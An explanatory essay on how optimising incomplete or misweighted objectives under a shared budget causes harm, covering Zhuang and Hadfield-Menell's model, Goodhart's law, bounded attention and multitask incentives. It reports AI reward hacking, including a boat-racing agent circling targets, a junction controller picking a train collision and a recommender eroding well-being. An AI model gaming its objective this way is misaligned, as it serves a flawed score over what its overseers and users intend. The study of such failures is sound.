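# How optimising an incomplete or misweighted objective under limited resources can lead to catastrophe

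## What are ignored and misweighted outcomes?

An ignored outcome is something of value that an objective leaves out. A misweighted outcome is something of value that the objective includes but gives too much or too little weight. Either fault can do serious harm when a person, an organisation or a machine pursues the objective with limited resources, because time and money spent on what the objective counts can't be spent on anything else. Economists, management scholars, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have all described this problem, mostly under different names, and some have built mathematical models of when it causes serious harm.

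In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth describes a university department that wants to do good research but finds it hard to measure, so it decides to maximise the number of papers it publishes. At first this helps. But staff have limited hours, and eventually they can publish more only by spending less effort on each paper. They stop caring whether a paper is original or significant and publish many variations of the same one, so the research gets worse even as the number of papers keeps rising.

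*True utility* is the function that ranks states of the world by everything the person or group cares about, which here is everything that makes for good research. It depends on several *attributes*, such as the number of papers, their originality and their significance, only some of which can be measured. The *proxy* is the simplified objective that the department maximises instead, in this case its publication count. The *budget* is the constraint that makes it impossible to raise every attribute at once, here the limited supply of staff hours. Each attribute also has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take. The floor for originality, for example, is a wholly unoriginal paper. The *feasible set* contains all the states that the budget and the floors allow.

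*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the formal version. Its model was meant for a person instructing a robot, though Neth points out that it fits a department just as well. A state *s* is a list of numbers, one for each attribute. A function *C* measures the state's resource use relative to the budget, and the state is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and no attribute lies below its floor. True utility *U* and *C* both rise whenever any attribute rises, so more of each attribute is better but uses more of the budget.

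In Neth's model, the "true utility" function can stand for moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and nobody has to be able to write it down. A department that could write it down and measure it would have little need for a publication count. The model doesn't assume that one correct number captures the goodness of everything, but the function must determine tradeoffs, such as how much extra significance would make up for one paper fewer. Where the attributes are the well-being of different people, this requires some way to compare one person's gain with another's loss, an old difficulty that Neth deliberately sets aside.

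### Three kinds of faulty proxy

Neth distinguishes three ways in which a proxy *Û* can differ from true utility. Let *x* be the number of papers and *y* their significance, each on a suitable scale.

A *subset proxy* leaves out at least one attribute. The publication count is one:

*U* = *x* + *y*, but *Û* = *x*.

A *tradeoff proxy* includes every attribute but may exchange them at the wrong rates. Neth's example is someone who has no idea how much each attribute matters and simply adds them up:

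*U* = α*x* + β*y*, but *Û* = *x* + *y*.

Suppose significance really matters three times as much as volume, so that α is 1 and β is 3. A department that trades one unit of significance for slightly more than one unit of volume raises its proxy but loses almost two units of true utility.

A *correlated proxy* rests on something that people do not value in itself but that tends to go along with what they do value. A department that cares only about significance might count citations, *z*, because significant papers usually attract more of them:

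*U* = *y*, but *Û* = *z*.

The correlation between citations and significance may hold only while nobody is trying to exploit it. Once staff set out to collect citations, they can find ways to get them that have nothing to do with significance. Neth notes that such correlations can vanish under optimisation pressure, the extent to which the optimiser pushes the world towards states that score highest on its proxy.

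Real measures often ignore some outcomes and misweight others. Gross domestic product, which Neth lists as a common stand-in for welfare, leaves some things out and adds up the rest at market prices.

A subset proxy has the same formula as a tradeoff proxy that gives the omitted attributes zero weight, but proofs about subset proxies do not automatically apply when every attribute has some weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Their proof relies on the fact that lowering an omitted attribute does not lower the proxy's value, which is no longer true once the attribute has even a small weight. Whether wrong weights alone can cause a disaster is therefore a separate question, which *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies using a model in which the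 proxy depends on every attribute.

### Three meanings of a bad result

Suppose now that the department has pushed its publication count as high as it will go. Is that a bad result? It depends on the comparison, and a small example of Neth's has numbers that bring this out. Neth's attributes are happiness and beauty, but the arithmetic serves equally well for papers and significance. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, both floors are 0, and the budget is

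2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20,

so that each further unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the unit before.

The department would do best to divide its effort equally. Both attributes would then be about 3.32, and true utility about 6.64. If it maximises *x* alone, the number of papers rises to about 4.25 and significance drops to 0, so true utility ends at about 4.25.

| Compared with | True utility there | The final state, at 4.25, is |
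|---|---|---|
| the best attainable state | 6.64 | worse by about 2.4 |
| a start with both attributes at 3 | 6 | worse by about 1.75 |
| a start with both attributes at 2 | 4 | better by about 0.25 |
| a disaster threshold set at 3 | 3 | above the threshold |

Neth calls the shortfall from the best attainable state the *ideal proxy loss*. This is the right figure for deciding whether to seek a better objective. If finding and maximising true utility would reduce utility by less than 2.4 units, the department should do it. The shortfall from the starting state is the *actual proxy loss*, which shows whether the department would have done better to leave things alone. Since the starting state is feasible, the actual loss can never exceed the ideal one, but it can be negative. A weak department that began with both attributes at 2 has improved by chasing publications, even though it has missed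 most of what it could have achieved.

People usually call a result a catastrophe when it falls below some fixed level, wherever things began, and neither comparison captures this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *u-costly* when maximising the proxy is guaranteed to bring true utility down to some level *u* or lower. Cross and colleagues define a similar notion under uncertainty, calling an objective *η-catastrophic* if the expected value of the outcome, by human standards, ends at or below η as optimising power grows without limit. This must hold for every optimiser that fits their definition and every set of starting probabilities that rules no state out. Both definitions leave the level open, so if it is set high, an outcome can fall below it and still be tolerable.

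The formal results differ in which of these losses they prove. Showing that omitted attributes end at their floors does not by itself prove any of them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that such a state "may not even be suboptimal". Their main theorem shows that, under a condition on true utility and the budget, maximising the proxy takes true utility below any given threshold if the floor is low enough. In the department's case, if significance could fall to −5, perhaps because bad papers mislead other researchers, the same pursuit of publications would end with a true utility of about −0.7, well below the threshold of 3.

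With the floor at 0, this does not happen, and Neth objects for this reason that the theorem does not show that proxy optimisation actually makes things worse. Neth's own conditions guarantee a loss relative to the best attainable state and, in a stronger version, relative to the starting state, but they do not establish how large either loss is. Whether optimising a proxy is "provably harmful" therefore depends on what the harm is measured against and how low the floors are.

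### Where the idea comes from

The idea appears in the story of King Midas, which is much older than the models. Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and he starves because his food turns to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open with this story and treat the wish as an incomplete representation of what Midas wanted. The story can also be read as involving limited resources, since a loaf that turns to gold can no longer be eaten.

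The standard reference in management research is Steven Kerr's 1975 article on organisations that reward one thing, A, while hoping for another, B. An updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), observes that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". This is very nearly a description of optimising a subset proxy, with effort as the limited resource.

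Boettger and Greer (1994) disagreed with Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible response. If they are right, a gap between what an organisation rewards and what it wants doesn't prove that somebody made a mistake. But people still have the incentive Kerr described to neglect the unrewarded goal, so the organisation will need another way to protect it.

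Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 published a paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom. In Neth's wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The law is broader than the problem of ignored and misweighted outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite 2018 work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Competition for a shared budget is a more specific explanation of why a measure might fail as a target.

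Kerr and Goodhart had warned that measures distort behaviour. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a much stronger claim, that a small error in specifying human values can destroy nearly everything of value. He argued that human value has many parts, and that losing just one of several of them could leave the future with almost nothing worth having. For example, an optimiser with every human value except the wish for novelty might settle on a single excellent experience and repeat it for ever. Cross and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with calling value "fragile" in this sense. As they state the thesis, if one modifies an accurate description of human values and optimises the world for the modified version, the resulting world will not be valuable by the original standard. Yudkowsky supported the thesis with examples and informal argument, and attempts to prove something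 like it came later.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a 2014 contribution to a discussion on the website Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

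The "often" is a sensible hedge. An objective that omits a variable gives the optimiser no reason to protect or move it, so a variable unconnected to the others might stay where it was. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the limited budget gives the optimiser a reason to move it. Any resources an omitted attribute uses could go to an attribute that the proxy counts, so the optimiser gains by cutting the omitted attribute, and the extreme value is always its minimum.

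### Bugs in the scorer

A proxy can also diverge from true utility without any competition for resources. Suppose the university's publication database counts a paper twice if someone enters it under two spellings of the title. A head of department who notices this can double the count in an afternoon. The new count is worthless as a measure of research, but the papers are as significant as before, because almost no effort has moved from one attribute to another. If staff spent weeks searching for such tricks, they would use up effort from the limited budget, and research would suffer.

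Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell distinguish the two failures. They use "negative side effects" for what happens when designers leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter, and "reward hacking" for optimisation that exploits a loophole in how the objective is written. Neth uses "reward hacking" more broadly, for unexpected and often undesirable behaviour that comes from maximising a simplified reward. That would cover the department's many near-identical papers as well as the double entries.

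An objective may also put the wrong value on a single state. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last is 0 because that setting makes two trains collide. The system's objective gives the first three settings the same values but gives the collision a value of 1. If the system optimises this objective, it will choose the collision, even though the two objectives differ on only one setting and a safer setting would have used no more resources.

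## Why do limited resources lead to outcomes being ignored or misweighted?

Writing an objective takes time and money, so designers leave things out, and the objective can be faulty before anyone starts to pursue it. Even when the objective is right, working out which option best serves it takes effort, so an optimiser with limited resources can still overlook something important.

### Why designers leave things out

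Economists and lawyers have studied the first problem in contracts for decades. Suppose a buyer promises to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses a similar promise to show how a contract can look complete and still miss what the parties intend. The parties don't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the reward for every action in every state of the world, and so align the seller's incentives perfectly with the buyer's aims.

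People can't usually write such a contract. They fail to think of every circumstance. Even when they think of one, working out and drafting a term for it takes effort. Enforcing the term takes more effort, because courts need evidence and complicated contracts cause more disputes. Some matters are *non-contractible*, meaning that a court couldn't observe or verify them at a reasonable cost, or that nobody can describe them unambiguously.

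Drafting costs can justify some omissions. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a hurricane, and a clause covering it would cost $50 to draft and save the parties $200 if one hit. The clause is worth $2 on average, so they should leave it out. If it would save them $200,000, it would be worth $2,000 and they should write it. Drafting costs are therefore a poor explanation when a contract omits something with a large expected cost. The parties more likely didn't think of it, underestimated it or had no way to enforce a term about it.

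Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give much the same reasons for faulty reward functions. A reward function gives an AI system a score for each action in each state, so it serves roughly the same purpose as a contract. Its designers can't foresee everything and have limited engineering time, and some rewards would require solving learning problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

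The paper concludes that "reward misspecification is not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The boat race shows only that designers can miss something, so the claim that misspecification is largely unavoidable rests mainly on the comparison with contracts, where the evidence goes back much further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model limits how many attributes the proxy can include. If true utility depends on *L* attributes, the proxy can include at most *J*^max, which is always less than *L*. They justify this cap by citing engineering and cognitive constraints, but they don't derive it from any particular constraint. They therefore assume that the objective is incomplete and prove what follows.

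The cap doesn't determine which attributes the designer will omit either, but ease of measurement probably influences the choice. In the paper's example of a content recommender, advertising revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue. Attributes that are hard to measure can still be important, so a designer who includes whatever is simplest to measure can easily omit what matters most.

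People leave some objectives incomplete on purpose. Parties to a contract who expect to know more later may leave a term open and renegotiate, or rely on a court to fill the gap. AI designers can similarly release a system and plan to improve its reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that designers then have to weigh the risks of releasing a misaligned system now against the better information they could get by waiting.

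A gap in a contract does not always lead to neglect. Suppose only the agent knows what a project will cost. The principal, the person who wants it done, can sell the agent the whole project for a lump sum. The agent then keeps all the returns, and so has a reason to look after everything that affects them, including things nobody thought to list. But this works only if the agent can afford the price and doesn't mind bearing the risk, and it doesn't protect other people affected by the project. Law and custom also fill gaps in human contracts by supplying terms the parties never wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way.

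### How costly attention leads people to ignore rare problems

Even if the head of the university department knows exactly what good research is, she can't think about everything that bears on each decision. *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014) models someone in this position. "Sparsity" means that the person's picture of the world contains only a few of the many variables that could matter.

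The agent chooses an action *a*, and its utility *u*(*a*, *x*) depends on *a* and on circumstances *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. Each *x*ᵢ measures how far a circumstance departs from its default, which is typically its expected value. The agent chooses how much attention *m*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, to give each circumstance, and acts as if the departure were *m*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. It perceives the circumstance correctly when *m*ᵢ is 1 and assumes the default when *m*ᵢ is 0.

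Attention has a mental cost, κ per unit in the version that Gabaix recommends for most purposes. The agent first chooses the attention levels that minimise the expected loss from misperception plus this cost, and then takes the action that looks best. If the circumstances are uncorrelated, the solution is

*m*ᵢ = max(0, 1 − κ / (σᵢ² (∂*a*/∂*x*ᵢ)² |*u*ₐₐ|)).

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the circumstance, ∂*a*/∂*x*ᵢ is how much a change in it should alter the action, and |*u*ₐₐ| is how sharply utility curves downwards around the best action. The agent ignores a circumstance altogether when

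|σᵢ · ∂*a*/∂*x*ᵢ| ≤ √(κ / |*u*ₐₐ|).

The agent ignores anything whose typical effect on the decision is small. This can include circumstances that rarely arise but have an enormous effect when they do.

For example, let *a* be the number of hours that staff spend checking a paper before publication. Depending on its difficulty, a paper needs 2 hours more or 2 hours less than usual. One paper in 10,000 contains fabricated data and needs 50 extra hours. Let the loss be half the square of the gap between the hours needed and the hours spent, and let κ be 1. The cut-off is then a standard deviation of 1.

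Difficulty has a standard deviation of 2, so it gets attention of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Staff adjust by 1.5 hours when they should adjust by 2, and lose 0.125 on every paper. Fabrication has a variance of about 50²/10,000 = 0.25, so its standard deviation is about 0.5. This is below the cut-off, so staff ignore fabrication and lose about 1,250 when a fabricated paper arrives.

So the department misweights difficulty and ignores fabrication. It loses an average of 0.125 per paper to each fault, but the losses from misweighting difficulty are small and steady, while the loss from ignoring fabrication comes all at once. By the agent's own standard this is not a mistake, because full attention to fabrication would create a loss of 1 per paper to prevent an average loss of only 0.125.

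Gabaix's agent would make a mistake if the loss from an extreme case grew faster than the square of the gap. The agent estimates the expected loss with a quadratic approximation taken at the default, which is exact only when utility is linear-quadratic and is otherwise reliable only for small departures. Suppose we add to the loss 0.16 times the fourth power of the gap. For a gap of half an hour, the loss rises only from 0.125 to 0.135. For a gap of 50 hours, it rises from 1,250 to about a million, so the average loss from ignoring fabrication is now about 100 per paper, far more than the attention cost of 1. But the extra term doesn't change the curvature at the default, so the agent still gives fabrication no attention.

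The agent in this example decides what to attend to before seeing the paper, based on the usual size of each circumstance. Gabaix also considers an agent who decides after seeing the circumstances, based on their actual size. That agent would give attention of 0.9996 to a case needing 50 extra hours. The model therefore predicts that people neglect rare problems only when they decide in advance what to look for, as they do when they write a checklist or design a monitoring system.

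Whether people ignore a rare problem or underweight it depends on how the effort of paying attention rises as they pay more of it. If the effort rises with the square of attention, every circumstance gets at least a little. Fabrication would get attention of about 0.11, so staff would spend between 5 and 6 of the 50 extra hours they needed.

Gabaix cites studies that measure partial attention. Chetty, Looney and Kroft estimated that shoppers give taxes about 35% of their proper weight. Allcott and Wozny estimated that car buyers give fuel prices 72% of their proper weight, although Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer could not rule out full attention in the same setting. These studies support the idea that people underweight some information, but they concern everyday prices, and Gabaix acknowledges that no experiment had established the exact form of the attention function.

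Gabaix's agent always has the right utility function but misapplies it. The same neglect can also produce a wrong objective. If the head of department never thinks about fabrication and then writes the department's targets, she will leave it out, and staff who might otherwise have noticed the problem will have to follow those targets.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2015), in *Inattention to rare events*, model how people with limited attention prepare for disasters. Their examples are the global financial crisis, the European debt crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Key decision-makers were unprepared for all three. Agents in the model plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. In a later version, *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events*, agents end up with the same probability-weighted expected loss from bad decisions in every contingency. If one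 contingency is a thousand times less likely than another, the expected loss from bad decisions when it happens must therefore be a thousand times larger.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt predict that people will be unprepared when an event is unlikely, when the right response has little to do with what is right in normal times, and when each person does best by acting much as others do. Limited liability makes preparation worse, presumably because decision-makers know that part of the loss will fall on someone else. In the model in *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence* (Sundaresan, 2022), it is optimal for inattentive agents to ignore sufficiently unlikely events completely. When one occurs, their beliefs scatter and they find it harder to decide what to prepare for next. "Optimal" in these models means best for the agents given the effort that thinking takes, so the result may still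 be bad for others.

### How a small sample misses a disaster

An optimiser may know that a disaster is possible and still fail to take it into account. Many decisions have too many possible outcomes to consider one by one, so a natural shortcut is to imagine or simulate a few and average them.

Suppose an agent is offered a gamble that pays 1, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000. The expected value is 0.999 − 10, or about −9, so the agent should decline. But if the agent estimates this value by averaging 100 outcomes drawn at random according to their true probabilities, the chance that none of them is the loss is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The average is then exactly 1, and the agent accepts.

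The sampling method is statistically unbiased, because its estimates average out at the correct −9. But the agent has to decide using only one estimate. In 10% of cases it draws at least one loss, and the estimate is about −104 on average. In the other 90% it draws no losses, so the estimate is too high and leads the agent to choose the option that risks the loss.

The problem gets worse as disasters become rarer and larger. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million. The expected value is still about −9, but 100 samples will now miss the loss 99.99% of the time. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) calculate in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that an agent would need almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of drawing a one-in-a-million event. Even in Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one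 in six, an agent needs 51 samples to refuse at least 99.99% of the time.

The objective is correct in all of these cases. The agent counts the loss at its full value of 10,000 and assigns it the right probability, but the loss doesn't appear in the sample. Taking more samples would fix this, but it wouldn't help a department whose objective leaves out significance.

### Should a limited agent exaggerate extreme outcomes?

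Lieder and colleagues argue that an agent with little time should deliberately draw extreme outcomes more often than they occur. In the simplest version of their method, *utility-weighted sampling*, the chance of drawing outcome *o* is proportional to

*p*(*o*) × |Δ*u*(*o*)|,

where *p* is the outcome's probability and Δ*u* is the gain or loss in utility from taking the action. The agent then partly corrects for the exaggeration by giving each sampled outcome a weight of 1/|Δ*u*| in the average. For a choice between accepting and declining, this comes down to a simple rule. The agent counts how many of the imagined outcomes are gains and how many are losses, and goes with the majority.

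In the gamble above, the sampling weight is 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 for the gain and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 for the loss. A single draw therefore produces the loss about 91% of the time.

| Sampling method | Number of samples | Chance of correctly declining |
|---|---|---|
| by true probability | 100 | about 10% |
| by true probability | 3,000 | about 95% |
| utility-weighted | 1 | about 91% |
| utility-weighted | 3 | about 98% |

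This sampling method gives a biased estimate. If the single draw is the loss, the agent estimates the gamble's value at −10,000. The average estimate is about −9,092, while the true value is −9. An estimate's error comes from its bias and its variance, and the part due to bias shrinks faster as the number of samples rises. Lieder and colleagues therefore accept the bias and choose the sampling method that keeps variance low.

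That reasoning is weakest when the agent has very few samples, which is when it most needs help. With one sample of our gamble, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 9,500 for the utility-weighted estimate and about 316 for ordinary sampling, yet the utility-weighted agent makes the right choice far more often. With 100 utility-weighted samples, about 91 would be losses and 9 gains, and the estimate would be about −9.

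Exaggerating losses can also lead people to decline gambles they should accept. If the possible loss were only 500, the expected value would be about +0.5. One utility-weighted sample would still produce the loss a third of the time, and the agent would then wrongly decline. Lieder and colleagues give overreaction to terrorism as a real example of overestimated risk. So a limited agent may have to choose between missing some disasters and giving others too much weight.

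People do seem to overestimate how common extreme events are. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and to rate how extreme each event was. Among the 78 who passed attention checks, people tended to overestimate the more extreme events by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 but slightly underestimated headaches. The correlation was much weaker across individual judgements, at 0.14, and the results did not clearly show that people overestimated serious injury or illness, although they rated it among the most extreme events. Media coverage could explain part of the pattern, since Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people overestimate the kinds of death that get more coverage.

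People tend to exaggerate extreme outcomes, but they can still overlook a disaster they have never experienced, because an outcome missing from memory can't come to mind, however bad it would be. Lieder and colleagues note that people tend to overweight small probabilities that are described to them but underweight those they learn from experience, partly because they have never seen the rare outcome or have forgotten it.

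Utility-weighted sampling also depends on having the right utilities. An outcome that doesn't affect the objective has a Δ*u* of 0, so it is never drawn. For example, if a department cares only about its publication count, a fabricated paper counts as much as an honest one, so an optimiser that looks for the most extreme outcomes has no reason to look for fabrication.

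## How does a shared budget turn an omission into a loss?

Leaving something out of an objective does harm only when it competes for a shared budget with what the objective includes. A department that counts only its papers could still write good ones if quality and quantity didn't draw on the same budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out how much the omitted thing loses when they do.

### The model

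In the model, a person wants to improve the world but can only do so through a robot. The person gives the robot a proxy to maximise, which counts only some of the attributes the person cares about. The proxy is continuous and rises whenever any counted attribute rises.

The world starts in a feasible state, and the robot changes it gradually, keeping every state along the way feasible. The robot must eventually bring the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value, or raise it without limit if there is no highest value. The model doesn't otherwise restrict the route, so the person can't predict which attributes will change first.

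The robot is connected to true utility only through the proxy. Neth points out that the basic model also simplifies by leaving out uncertainty and having the optimiser cause every change in the world.

### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that omitted attributes end at their floors if the robot settles on a final state. The proof starts by supposing the opposite, for example that the robot has settled on a state where significance, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor.

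1. Lower significance slightly, without going below the floor. The proxy doesn't depend on significance, so its value stays the same.
2. The resource use *C* rises with every attribute, so lowering significance reduces it. Some of the budget is now free.
3. Because *C* is continuous, the free budget will pay for at least a small rise in an attribute that the proxy counts, such as the number of papers.
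4. The proxy is now higher than before, and the new state is feasible. The robot therefore hadn't reached the proxy's maximum, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Neth's budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, where *x* is again the number of papers and *y* is their significance. The state (4, 2) uses the whole budget, since 16 + 4 = 20. Lowering *y* to 1 reduces its share of the budget from 4 to 2, so 2^*x* can rise to 18, which puts *x* at about 4.17. Lowering *y* to 0 reduces its share to 1, and *x* can rise to about 4.25. The robot can keep trading *y* for *x* until *y* reaches its minimum.

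The proof doesn't use true utility. Neth notes that this makes the theorem more general, because only the proxy has to rise with the attributes it counts. The theorem therefore covers proxies that are correlated with what they stand in for. If a department maximises citations as a stand-in for significance, and both take staff time, significance will end at its minimum. Neth offers this as one explanation of why such correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

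### What happens without a shared budget

A conference referee who reviewed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that the "component-wise strict increase assumptions are doing a lot of work". In Theorem 1, the important assumption is that *C* rises with every attribute. This makes the budget shared, and the second step of the proof fails without it.

Suppose that papers and significance had separate limits, so that *x* and *y* could each be anything from 0 to 4. Reducing significance would then free no resources for more papers. The robot would raise *x* to 4, and the proxy would be equally high whether *y* was 0, 2 or 4. Significance might fall, but maximising the proxy wouldn't require it to. A department is in roughly this position if it has a fund that it may spend only on public lectures, because cancelling the lectures wouldn't free that money for papers. But if its own staff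 give the lectures, cancelling them would free staff time for papers, so the two would still share a limited resource.

The proof also fails when an omitted attribute helps to produce a counted one. Suppose staff divide 10 hours a day between rest and writing, and their output is the hours of rest multiplied by the hours of writing. Maximising output gives them 5 hours of rest. That may be less than they need, but it is far above the floor of 0, because staff with no rest would write nothing. A little rest lets staff write more papers within the same budget, so *C* doesn't rise with every attribute.

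A shared budget doesn't force a loss if it never runs out. Suppose the total budget is 3, a significance of *y* uses *y* of it, and *x* papers use 1 − 2^(−*x*), which is always less than 1. Total use rises with both attributes, as the model requires. But a department with *y* at 2 can keep publishing more papers forever without giving up any significance. It never settles on a final state, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

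### Two attributes and one budget

In Neth's example, a department that maximises *x* ends at about (4.25, 0), where true utility, *x* + *y*, is 4.25.

Suppose the department starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of budget. It can spend the other 4 on papers without reducing significance. This takes it to about (3.58, 3) and raises true utility from 6 to 6.58. The department is now on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise without another falling. From here it can publish more only by giving up significance.

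On the frontier, a small rise in *x* lowers *y* by 2^(*x* − *y*) times as much. When the two attributes are equal, *y* falls by as much as *x* rises. As *x* rises further above *y*, each further increase in *x* lowers *y* by more.

| State | Budget used | True utility | Significance given up per unit of papers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 6 | 4 |
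| (4.17, 1) | 20 | 5.17 | 9 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 19 |

*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which raising the proxy further lowers true utility. Here it begins at (3.58, 3). By (4, 2) the department has lost all the true utility it had gained, and it then gives up its last 2 units of significance for another quarter unit of papers.

A department that starts at (2, 2) has more to gain, because it is using only 8 units of budget. It can move to (4, 2) without giving up any significance, which raises true utility from 4 to 6. It then follows the same path as the first department and also ends at 4.25, so it keeps only 0.25 of the 2 units it gained.

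In both routes, the department uses up its spare budget before it sacrifices anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a robot "efficient" if it gives up omitted attributes only in order to raise counted ones. Their basic model doesn't require this, so a robot could drop significance to 0 at the start and raise the number of papers later. It would end in the same place, but true utility might never rise above its starting level.

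### The content recommender

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that chooses which posts to show people. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out the other two.

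The paper describes a system that starts with a random or chronological ranking, and so with high diversity and well-being. Suppose the starting state is (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget and is worth 16. Suppose also that the proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, and that the optimiser raises these two together while the other two fall together.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
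|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the gain in true utility per unit of budget spent on it, in the current state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define it as

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

which for this system is 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity has a sensitivity of about 0.07. Moving a little budget from diversity to revenue therefore does a lot of good, even though the proxy ignores diversity. At (5, 5, 5, 5) every attribute has a sensitivity of 0.1, and true utility is as high as the budget allows. Beyond that point the omitted attributes have the higher sensitivity, so each further transfer does harm.

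Designers who watched only the proxy would see it rise throughout. Much of the damage comes at the very end, when the proxy's last increase, from 14 to 14.14, reduces true utility by 1.86.

The size of the loss depends on how many attributes the proxy omits. If it counted only one of the four, the system would end with a true utility of 10. If it counted three, true utility would be about 17.3, which is below the best possible 20 but above the starting 16. The designers would therefore still have a reason to run the system if the proxy left out one attribute, even though that attribute would end at 0.

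Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that true utility ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy counts. They attribute this to their Theorem 2, which concerns unlimited losses when the attributes' minimum values are low enough. The example meets that theorem's stated condition but breaks one of the model's basic assumptions, that raising an attribute always uses more of the budget. The example calculates each attribute's use of the budget by squaring its value, so raising a negative attribute towards zero uses less. Raising diversity from −5 to −4, for instance, would reduce the amount it uses from 25 to 16.

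Lowering the floors on diversity and well-being would therefore not change the outcome. Even if both could fall to −5, the optimiser would stop at 0, because pushing them lower would use budget that it could spend on revenue. True utility would still end at 14.14, so the loss in this example is limited.

Whether there is a loss depends on the starting state. From (0, 0, 7, 7), which also has high diversity and well-being but is worth only 14, the same optimisation would give a small gain. Neth's budget behaves differently below zero, because 2^*y* keeps shrinking as *y* falls. Lowering that floor does make the final state worse.

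### When people have limited effort

Economists had found a similar problem with human workers decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect things like curiosity and creative thinking. They thought a fixed wage would be better.

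In the version of the model that fits this dispute, a teacher can divide her effort between tasks however she likes, and the burden on her depends only on her total effort. She is willing to do some work without a bonus, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people can enjoy their work up to a point and need extra pay only to go beyond it.

Suppose a teacher spends *p* hours a day on tested skills and *q* hours on untested ones. She is happy to work 8 hours, and her personal cost is ½(*p* + *q* − 8)². The teaching is worth 10√(*pq*) to the school, so it is worth nothing if she completely neglects either kind of skill.

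With a fixed wage, the teacher doesn't mind how she divides her 8 hours, so the school can ask her to spend 4 on each kind of skill. The teaching is then worth 40.

Now suppose the school adds a bonus of 1 for each hour's worth of tested skills, as measured by the test. The teacher earns 1 for every hour she moves from untested to tested skills, at no personal cost, so she moves them all. She then works one extra hour for the bonus, at a personal cost of 0.5. She now spends 9 hours on tested skills, more than twice as many as before, but none on the others, so the teaching is worth 0. Even a bonus of 0.01 would make her abandon the untested skills.

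This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best, even when a good measure is available and workers respond strongly to incentives. More generally, they find that the case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for the same attention become harder to measure.

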